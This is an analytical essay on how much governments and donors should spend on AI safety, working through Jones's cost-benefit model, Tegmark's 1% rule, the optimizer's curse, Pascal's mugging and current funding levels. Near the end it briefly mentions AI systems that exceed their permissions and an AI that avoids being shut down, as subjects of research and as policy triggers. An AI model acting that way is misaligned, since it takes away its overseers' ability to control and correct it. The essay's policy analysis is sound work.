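Willingness to pay (WTP) is the value, in years of GDP, of removing all the removable risk. At the baseline it is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1, so spending is worthwhile under the model. But ten years of spending cost ten times as much as one year, so T should also multiply the right side, and it cancels. This leaves 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. By this approximation, each year's GDP spent on safety reduces risk by an amount worth only 0.3 of a year's GDP, so the right amount to spend is zero.

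If the cost counts in every year, only one of the twelve cases Jones reports in detail still justifies any spending. This is the case that includes future people, and the amount falls from 29.5% of GDP to about 2.7%.

Research on AI safety may still be a good investment. In Jones's baseline, lowering the risk by a quarter of a percentage point takes about $29 trillion, a year of American GDP, which is a very pessimistic assumption. If the same reduction took a tenth of the money and the other baseline assumptions stayed the same, optimal spending in the model would be about 2% of GDP a year, with the cost counted in every year. No gain in effectiveness could justify spending 15.8%, because that would cost more than removing the whole risk is worth. Nobody knows how well safety spending works, and in slides from July 2025, Jones listed the evidence on this among his open questions.

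### From a singularity to extinction

Even if Jones's figures were right, they wouldn't confirm Tegmark's rule, because the two men's one percents measure different things. Jones's 1% is the risk that AI kills everyone within about a decade. Tegmark's is the chance of a singularity within a lifetime, and that singularity might be wonderful. To compare them, we have to multiply Tegmark's 1% by the chance that a singularity would kill everyone. If that is 10%, the risk of extinction is

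1% × 10% = 0.1%.

AI researchers typically give a much higher chance, 5% or 10%, of extinction or a similar disaster, but that is hard to reconcile with a chance of only 1% for a singularity.

The left side of Jones's rule is proportional to the risk. It equals 3 when the risk is 1%, so it falls to 1 when the risk is about 0.33%. Below that cut-off, the optimal spending in the model is zero. The rule approximates −ln(1 − ξ), which is 0.69 at the baseline, as ξ, which is 0.5. Without the approximation, the cut-off is about 0.24%.

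| Calculation | Cut-off for the risk of extinction | Share of singularities that must kill everyone for a 1% chance to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's approximation | 0.33% | 33% |
| Jones's full formula | 0.24% | 24% |
| Full formula, counting the cost in every year | 2.4% | impossible |

A risk of 0.1% is below all three cut-offs. The recommended amount rises steeply just above the cut-off. By Jones's full formula, a 1% chance of a singularity justifies spending about 0.6% of GDP a year if you think a quarter of singularities would kill everyone, and 8.3% if you think half would.

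We can also find an upper limit without the model. Removing a 0.1% risk of death ten years from now is worth 0.001 × $7.5 million, or $7,500 per person. Spread over ten years, that is $750 a year, or 0.9% of GDP per head. So if a 1% chance of a singularity means a 0.1% chance of extinction in about a decade, 1% of GDP is slightly more than removing the danger completely would be worth. Tegmark's figure is close to this limit only by coincidence, because the limit is proportional to the assumed chance that a singularity would be fatal.

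### If the danger is spread over 75 years

Tegmark's time window is much longer than Jones's. The model doesn't work for a danger 75 years away, because it lowers the value of life as the wait gets longer, and a forty-year-old with forty years left would have no years of life left by then.

Suppose instead that the danger is equally likely to come in any of the next 75 years. About 53% of it (40 out of 75) falls within the forty-year-old's remaining lifetime. If disaster strikes in that time, it costs her half of her remaining years on average. Removing a 1% risk spread out like this is therefore worth about

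0.01 × 0.53 × 0.5 × $10 million = $27,000

to her, and not $100,000. Removing a 0.1% risk is worth $2,700. If researchers needed all the money in the first ten years, that would be $270 a year, or 0.3% of GDP per head. Children have more years to lose, so the figure for them would be higher.

Spreading the extinction risk evenly over 75 years also makes it harder to reach Jones's cut-off of 0.24%, which applies to the risk within ten years. Only about 0.13 percentage points of a 1% risk fall in the first decade. To reach the cut-off, the total risk over 75 years must be about 1.8%. If one singularity in ten causes extinction, the chance of a singularity must then be about 18%.

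This is too strict if research done now also protects people fifty years from now. Some of it surely will, but researchers who wait will know more about the machines they are trying to make safe, and some of today's work will concern systems that nobody builds.

### Cheap research may come first

Jones's cut-off comes from the shape he chose for the risk function. In his model, the first billion dollars of safety research does almost exactly as much good as the thousandth billion. In most fields, people do the cheapest and most useful work early on, as in asteroid defence.

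In *Existential AI risk*, her published comment on Jones, Judith Chevalier (2025) estimates that asteroids pose a risk of about 2.4 in a million each year to the United States or a large part of it. Over ten years that is 0.0024%, a hundredth of the lower of Jones's two cut-offs. Since 2015 NASA has tracked dangerous asteroids and crashed a spacecraft into a harmless one to change its path. Chevalier guesses that this work halved the risk, for at most $3 billion. If a life is worth $7.5 million, halving the risk for ten years is worth about $31 billion to Americans, ten times what it cost.

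The same calculation shows how effective research on AI would have to be. If each life is worth $7.5 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $2,550 trillion, so removing a 0.1% risk of extinction is worth about $2.55 trillion to them.

| Total spending | Share of a 0.1% extinction risk it must remove to be worth the cost |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.04% |
| $10 billion | 0.4% |
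| $100 billion | 4% |
| $1 trillion | 39% |
| $3.26 trillion (1% of American GDP for ten years) | 128% |

If the danger is spread over 75 years, the share of the risk that each budget must remove is almost three times as high. Even so, a billion dollars would need to remove only about 1/900 of the risk, which seems quite plausible for a young field. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would have to remove 128% of the risk, which is impossible, so it fails this test however well the researchers do.

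A calculation in Jones's July slides makes the same point in another way. He assumed that raising the safety budget by 1% would lower the risk by 0.1% of its current size, so doubling the budget would lower it by about 7%. With this assumption and a risk of only 0.1%, his formula gives spending of 1.8% of GDP a year. Counting the cost in every year reduces that to 0.18%, or about $59 billion a year for the United States. The 0.1% reduction in risk was a guess, and he put a question mark beside it. In March he had assumed a reduction a tenth as large and a risk ten times as large, which also gave 1.8%.

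Some people doubt that research can do much. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the work, objects that the only known way to deal with the risk is to slow down AI dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is worth too much. Lashkari similarly notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops. In that case, much of what people would give up is the benefit of having AI sooner, which doesn't appear in any research budget. Gans may be right about the methods available today, but a research programme would aim to find others.

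### Paying to find out

Tegmark wanted the money partly for deciding what to do, and a study can be worth its cost even if it doesn't directly make anyone safer. Suppose the 0.1% risk of extinction is an average over a 5% chance that AI is on a dangerous path, where the risk is 2%, and a 95% chance that there is no danger. Suppose also that a $1 trillion safety programme would halve the risk if AI is on the dangerous path.

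If the danger is real, the programme is worth 1% of $2,550 trillion, or $25.5 trillion. A government that has to decide without knowing whether the danger is real should go ahead, but its expected gain is only about $0.3 trillion (5% of $25.5 trillion, minus the $1 trillion cost). A government that could find out first would pay for the programme only if the danger were real, so its expected gain would be about $1.2 trillion (5% of $24.5 trillion). Knowing the answer is therefore worth about $950 billion, because there is a 95% chance that it saves the $1 trillion cost of an unnecessary programme.

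No study could be that reliable, and weeks of discussion barely changed the minds of the forecasters in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. But evidence only a tenth as useful would still be worth tens of billions of dollars. Lashkari also points out that people learn about the danger while deciding how far to develop AI, whereas in Jones's model they decide everything at the start.

### Future people and good outcomes

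Caring about future people lowers the cut-off because more is at stake. When Jones counts one future generation, the lower of his two cut-offs falls from 0.24% to 0.08%, and a 0.1% risk then justifies spending 2.7% of GDP a year. If the cost counts in every year, it would take about eleven generations, each as large as the present one, before a 0.1% risk justified any spending on his assumptions about effectiveness. That is far more generations than a finance ministry would consider, but few for someone who thinks humanity could last for hundreds of thousands of years.

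A singularity might also go well, and research could make that more likely. In a 2024 paper, Jones asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. Using one common way of valuing money, Jones found that they should accept a 33% risk. If people care less about extra wealth once they are rich, they should accept only 2% or less, because the added wealth is worth little to them compared with staying alive. But if AI also cured enough diseases to halve death rates, even these people should accept a risk of about 25%.

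Most of the benefit would therefore come from longer life. If a good singularity doubled a forty-year-old's remaining years, the extra years would be worth about as much to her as the ones she already expects. Research that turned a deadly singularity into a good one would then be worth about twice as much as research that only prevented her death. The upper limit of 0.9% of GDP would rise to nearly 2%, and Tegmark's 1% would pass the test if researchers could remove more than half of the danger. Research that turned a disappointing singularity into a good one would add further value.

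### Earlier estimates

The judge Richard Posner put a price on extinction before Jones did. In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, he used a deliberately low figure of $600 trillion for the loss of the human race, or about $73,000 for each person now alive. Even at that value, removing a 0.1% risk of extinction would be worth $600 billion, though that is less than half of 1% of a year's world output.

Jason Matheny, in a 2007 article on reducing the risk of human extinction, counted future people as well. He assumed a one in a million chance that an asteroid would wipe out humanity this century, and imagined a $20 billion defence that would halve it. If humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, the defence saves 8 billion years of life on average, at $2.50 each. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, it saves 4,000 lives on average, at $5 million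 each. The defence would therefore be a reasonable purchase even for a government that ignored future people, and a much better one if it counted them.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley think that governments should not rely on the astonishing bargain. An argument that gives full weight to everyone who might ever live would also justify extreme sacrifices by people today, which voters in a democracy would never agree to. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more than governments now do. They propose measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and they expect these to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. If lives are valued as in Jones's model, a reduction that large in the risk of death would be worth more than six times its cost.

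But Shulman and Thornley start from a total risk much larger than 0.1%. If 0.1% were the entire risk, a programme would have to eliminate it to achieve the reduction they expect. Their argument supports spending tens of billions of dollars a year on several dangers together, not 1% of GDP on one.

Governments spend much less than any of these calculations suggest. Chevalier calculates that American spending on asteroid defense implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the value Jones uses. She suggests that the public may find small probabilities hard to judge, or may not think of extinction as the sum of everyone's individual deaths. Countries can also leave the work to others, since deflecting an asteroid protects every country. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. Chevalier expects this to be a bigger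 problem for AI, because a country that ignores the danger can also profit from developing AI faster.

### What donors and companies spend now

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main charitable funders of AI safety work. Its figures, many of them best guesses, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives to another. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave about $400 million of the 2025 total and may give $1 billion in 2026. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017.

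AI companies don't publish what they spend on safety. The research firm Glass.ai searched public sources such as LinkedIn profiles for people doing safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the count was too low but gave no figures of their own. If each of the 373 costs $1 million a year, the total is about $370 million, not including the computers they use.

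Donors and these four companies together would then spend a little over $2 billion in 2026, less than 0.01% of American GDP. That total includes some work on ordinary problems with chatbots and excludes government and university research. One percent of GDP would be about 150 times as much.

At the present rate, a decade of research would cost about $22 billion and would have to remove 0.9% of a 0.1% extinction risk to justify its cost. At Jones's $100 billion a year, it would have to remove 39% of that risk. Spending several times the present budget therefore looks easy to justify, even for someone who gives a singularity only a 1% chance. To support a budget as large as Tegmark's, she would need much more confidence in the researchers or much more concern for future generations.

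## Should a small and uncertain probability decide a budget?

The budgets in the previous section all depend on a probability that nobody can measure. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on forecasts of this kind. They discuss human extinction caused by AI, but much of their case also applies to a singularity.

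### Guesses that look like measurements

A car insurer can justify a forecast with the accident records of similar drivers, but a forecast of human extinction has no such reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual candidates, such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, provide no information about whether people will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them.

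A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ruined harvests worldwide, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a catastrophe. No comparable theory covers technological progress and politics.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and forecasters disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 0.12% or less.

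Track records can't easily show whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always states it, and the other never goes below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. The numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. A simpler test needs far fewer forecasts. If someone correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated dangers, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them happens, so if none does, her estimates were probably too high. But nobody has made 300 checkable forecasts about anything like a singularity.

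Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark scores or effects on employment, because forecasters can build a track record on them. Their argument is therefore weaker against estimates of when human-level AI will arrive than against estimates of what would happen afterward.

They expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, so they conclude that governments should reject such restrictions and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader answered that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that governments should also check that their policies help if the risk is high.

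The reader is right about the logic. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in effect that people who want to limit others' freedom must first justify their numbers. That is a reasonable rule for restrictions, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on research. A finance ministry that spends nothing is also acting on a judgement about the risk. It can at least try a range of probabilities. At the value Jones puts on American lives, $10 billion of research is worth its cost if it removes at least 0.4% of a 0.1% extinction risk, 4% of a 0.01% risk, or 39% of a 0.001% risk. The budget looks reasonable at the two higher risks and doubtful at the lowest, so a ministry can sometimes decide even when forecasters disagree tenfold.

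### The optimizer's curse

A forecaster who is as likely to guess too low as too high will still tend to overestimate the danger she ranks highest. Suppose that ten dangers each have a true chance of 1%, and that she is equally likely to estimate each one at 0.1%, 1% or 10%. There is a 98% chance (1 − (2/3)^10) that she puts the danger at the top of her list at 10%, ten times its true chance.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example in which three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of one. On average, the highest estimate is 0.85. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move every estimate towards the typical value for its kind, and to move the least reliable estimates the most.

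In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger titotal applied the idea to human extinction. The model contains 100 threats, each with a true probability of at least one in ten million, and threats ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare. An analyst's estimate of each probability is within a factor of 100 of the true value about 68% of the time. Her highest estimate is typically 60,000 times too high, or about 1,000 times too high if there are only ten threats.

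The curse also exaggerates dangers with little evidence behind them more than well-understood ones. When titotal made half the threats harder to estimate than the rest, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one but was actually a quarter as dangerous.

One reader objected that the result comes from the parameters, because the true risks span about two orders of magnitude and the errors span eight. titotal then tried smaller errors and more varied risks, and the top estimate was still typically more than 100 times too high. Another reader complained that the model leaves out learning from evidence and almost excludes serious threats from the start. Under titotal's assumptions, there is indeed only a 0.1% chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability of 1% or more. titotal admits that nobody can check the assumed distribution of risks,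 and that the curse would probably be weaker if an analyst's errors about different threats tended to go in the same direction.

The 60,000 is also a median, but a budget should depend on the average. In the model, when the estimate is 1%, the true risk is usually below one in a million but occasionally about 1%. The average over all these cases is about 1 in 85,000. That is still 850 times smaller than the estimate, but at Jones's value for a life, removing even this risk would be worth about $30 billion to Americans.

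Tegmark's worry came from a selection of this kind, since Edge asked all its contributors what people should worry about. That is a reason to discount the danger somewhat, but the size of the discount depends on the evidence gathered since then, which the model doesn't include.

### Pascal's mugging

Suppose an unarmed stranger asks a woman for $10 and promises to use magic powers to save a million billion lives in return. She thinks there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth. By that estimate, her $10 would save a thousand lives on average, which looks like a bargain. If she lowers her probability, he can promise to save more lives. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal reward is enough reason to believe in God. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same danger in arguments that count everyone who might ever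 live.

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, because otherwise they could give up everything they have for rewards they will almost certainly never see. His threshold is 5 × 10^−16, or one in two quadrillion, according to Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. Two French mathematicians set much higher thresholds, the Marquis de Condorcet at around one in 100,000 and Émile Borel at one in a million.

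Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any such threshold has a drawback. Suppose the woman is certain to live one more happy year. Someone offers her a 99% chance of ten years instead, then a 98% chance of a hundred, and so on. Each trade multiplies her chance by 0.99 and the reward by ten. If she always accepts, then after 3,506 trades her chance of living at all is below Monton's threshold, and she has given up a certain year for almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it recommends this. If she stops somewhere, she refuses an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, which they call timid. The only other alternative is to deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next, so that each trade is an improvement but the last position is no better than the first.

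Monton's rule is timid because it requires her to refuse the 3,506th trade, however large the reward. In Tomi Francis's summary of the paper, it is timid to run out of toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car on the way to the shop, and reckless to borrow from a loan shark for a party because you have a lottery ticket. Most people would rather be timid than reckless about the mugger. But a person can reasonably ignore a chance of one in two quadrillion without also ignoring a chance of one in a hundred.

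### Is one percent tiny?

Governments and insurers routinely act on risks of 1% or less. To compare Tegmark's 1% with those risks, we have to spread it over the years to 2100.

| Risk | Chance per year | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Flood in an area that American law counts as high-risk | 1% or more | Owners with federally backed mortgages must buy insurance |
| A loss large enough to ruin a European insurer | 0.5% | The insurer must hold enough capital to survive anything more likely |
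| Fire or lightning damage to an insured American home | about 0.25% | Most owners buy insurance |
| A singularity, if the chance by 2100 is 1% | 0.014% | |
| Extinction, if one singularity in ten is fatal | 0.0014% | |
| Death by flood for a person living behind a Dutch dike | 0.001% | The government aims to keep the risk below this level |

A 0.1% chance of extinction by 2100 is slightly higher than the risk of dying in a flood that the Dutch government accepts for any one resident over the same period. However, engineers can estimate flood risk from centuries of water levels, and there is no comparable record for estimating the risk of extinction.

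A second probability, the chance that the money makes the difference, matters more for a budget. By Jones's values, $1 billion is well spent if it has at least a 1 in 2.5 million chance of preventing extinction. Condorcet and Borel would ignore a chance that small, though Monton would not. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, point out that cycling 35 miles carries about a 1 in 1 million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. They suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. That would be 25 times the chance required by Jones's values, but their figure is also a guess.

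### Precautions have risks too

The precautionary principle can justify action without an estimate of probability. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version allows action but does not specify how much action to take. A stronger version forbids an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

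The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including precautions. Rejecting nuclear power may mean burning more coal, and delaying a new drug leaves sick people without it. A ban on advanced AI could similarly delay medical treatments or move the research to a country with weaker safeguards. People tend to notice the risks on only one side, which makes the principle seem to give a clear answer.

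Sunstein still thought it could be sensible to guard against the worst case when nobody can estimate a catastrophe's probability, provided that the precautions cost little and don't create comparable dangers. Research into AI's risks usually meets those conditions, but a worldwide ban would have trouble meeting either.

### If every danger claims one percent

Money for AI research has to be taken from other uses, and advocates of other causes can also claim a 1% chance of catastrophe. If a hundred causes each received 1% of GDP, they would use all of it and leave nothing for food.

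But if a hundred independent dangers each had a 1% chance of ending humanity, together they would have a 63% chance of doing so, and the world would be in terrible trouble. If only ten dangers are that serious, the combined chance is about 10%, and a government could spend $10 billion on each over a decade for 0.03% of American GDP a year. The objection is therefore strong against Tegmark's 1% of GDP but weak against modest research budgets.

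We also need arguments for a claim before we give it a 1% chance. Thorstad points out that anyone can invent dangers, such as a future in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would readily give this a probability below 10^−100. At most a hundred mutually exclusive futures can each have a 1% chance, so nearly all the futures that people could describe must be much less likely than that.

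Richard Chappell, the philosopher Thorstad was criticizing, replied that people can reasonably disagree about which claims need the most argument. They mainly disagreed about whether existential risk will fall to a very low level and stay there for a very long time, which matters only to people who count distant generations. A singularity at least has a proposed mechanism, and companies are already working on its first step.

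Crowding out is a more serious problem for charitable donors. Preventing malaria saves a life for roughly $5,000, so $1 billion could save about 200,000 people if the cost didn't rise. Spending the same amount on research with a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving all 8 billion people alive would save 80,000 on average. A donor who ignores future generations and trusts both figures should fund malaria prevention. But the research could still be a bargain for a government that pays $10 million to save one of its own citizens.

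### Two arguments for spending something

Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, tries to assume as little as possible. He sees no barrier in principle to superintelligence and thinks nobody can be confident that it is more than ten years away, so a reasonable person should give it at least a 1% chance within five years. He also thinks nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long. He concludes that a 1% chance of such a technology within a decade is enough to make further investigation and precautions urgent. The 1% is the chance of superintelligence, not of extinction, and he doesn't say how much to spend.

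A reader objected that the chance in any particular decade is far below 1%, since the breakthrough could come in so many different decades. Chappell answered that a decade isn't typical when progress is surprising and a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. The reader replied that computing also seemed to be advancing quickly in 1843, when Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerating what Charles Babbage's planned machine could do, but a general-purpose electronic computer took another hundred years. This is a good reason not to be confident that superintelligence is near, but it gives little reason to put the chance below 1%.

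The same reader also argued that AI safety already receives plenty of money and that nobody can study machines that don't exist. Spending is less than 0.01% of American GDP, which isn't plenty for a danger this large, if the danger is real. The second objection is more serious.

*Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?* is a 2026 essay whose author considers dangerous AGI highly unlikely within ten years. Its best argument is that money spent on safety later could achieve far more than money spent now. The essay's example is the accidental explosion of atomic bombs. People in the 1890s could have done almost nothing to prevent it, even if they had somehow foreseen the bombs, because they didn't know the physics, while by the 1940s engineers could do a great deal. If AGI will work in ways that nobody yet understands, much of today's safety research may likewise be useless.

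The author would therefore start with no more than a few million dollars, and give it to academic researchers who don't assume that AGI is near or dangerous. These researchers would study what technology could lead to AGI, whether anyone can predict its arrival, and whether it would threaten humanity. Funding would increase if they found more evidence of danger. The essay rightly notes that precaution alone can't justify a particular project. For example, someone who wants $100,000 to study how the *Tao Te Ching* could make AI safer has to show why that study would help.

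A budget of only a few million dollars is hard to defend, though. The essay's model is asteroid defence, where gathering information comes first, but the NASA telescope it praises costs more than $1 billion. The comparison with the 1890s also holds only if today's AI reveals little about future AI. Researchers can already study systems that exceed their permissions, and some of what they learn may carry over even if AGI works differently. Waiting is cheaper only if the warning comes early enough to train people and act on their findings.

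### Three decisions with different thresholds

A government can accept either argument for investigation without accepting a case for halting AI. It could fund research, prepare institutions such as inspectors and emergency plans, or restrict AI development. The table combines Jones's value of life with guesses about what each option would cost and achieve over ten years. The last column assumes that one singularity in ten would be fatal.

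| Decision | Cost | Share of extinction risk removed | Extinction risk needed | Chance of a singularity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund research | $10 billion | 1% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Prepare institutions | $50 billion | 2% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Restrict AI development | $16.3 trillion (5% of American GDP a year) | 20% | 3.2% | 32% |

These thresholds depend on what share of singularities would be fatal. If half would be, the figures in the last column fall to a fifth of their size, which puts the threshold for restrictions at 6.4%. Like Jones's cut-off, the thresholds also depend heavily on what the money achieves. If there is a 40% chance that a restriction backfires and raises the risk by as much as it was meant to lower it, its average benefit falls from 20% of the risk to 4%. The extinction risk needed to justify the restriction then rises to 16%, and if only one singularity in ten is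 fatal, even a certain singularity wouldn't justify it.

A government can also correct some mistakes more easily than others. It can end a research grant after a few years and lose only the money. Inspections take up companies' time, but they also produce information that would be useful even if the danger turned out to be smaller than expected or unrelated to a singularity. Restrictions take away freedoms and benefits that people already have, so Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a public justification applies most strongly to them.

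Research and inspection can also supply the evidence a government needs to decide on restrictions. The government could say in advance which findings would change its mind, such as the discovery of an AI system that can avoid being shut down.
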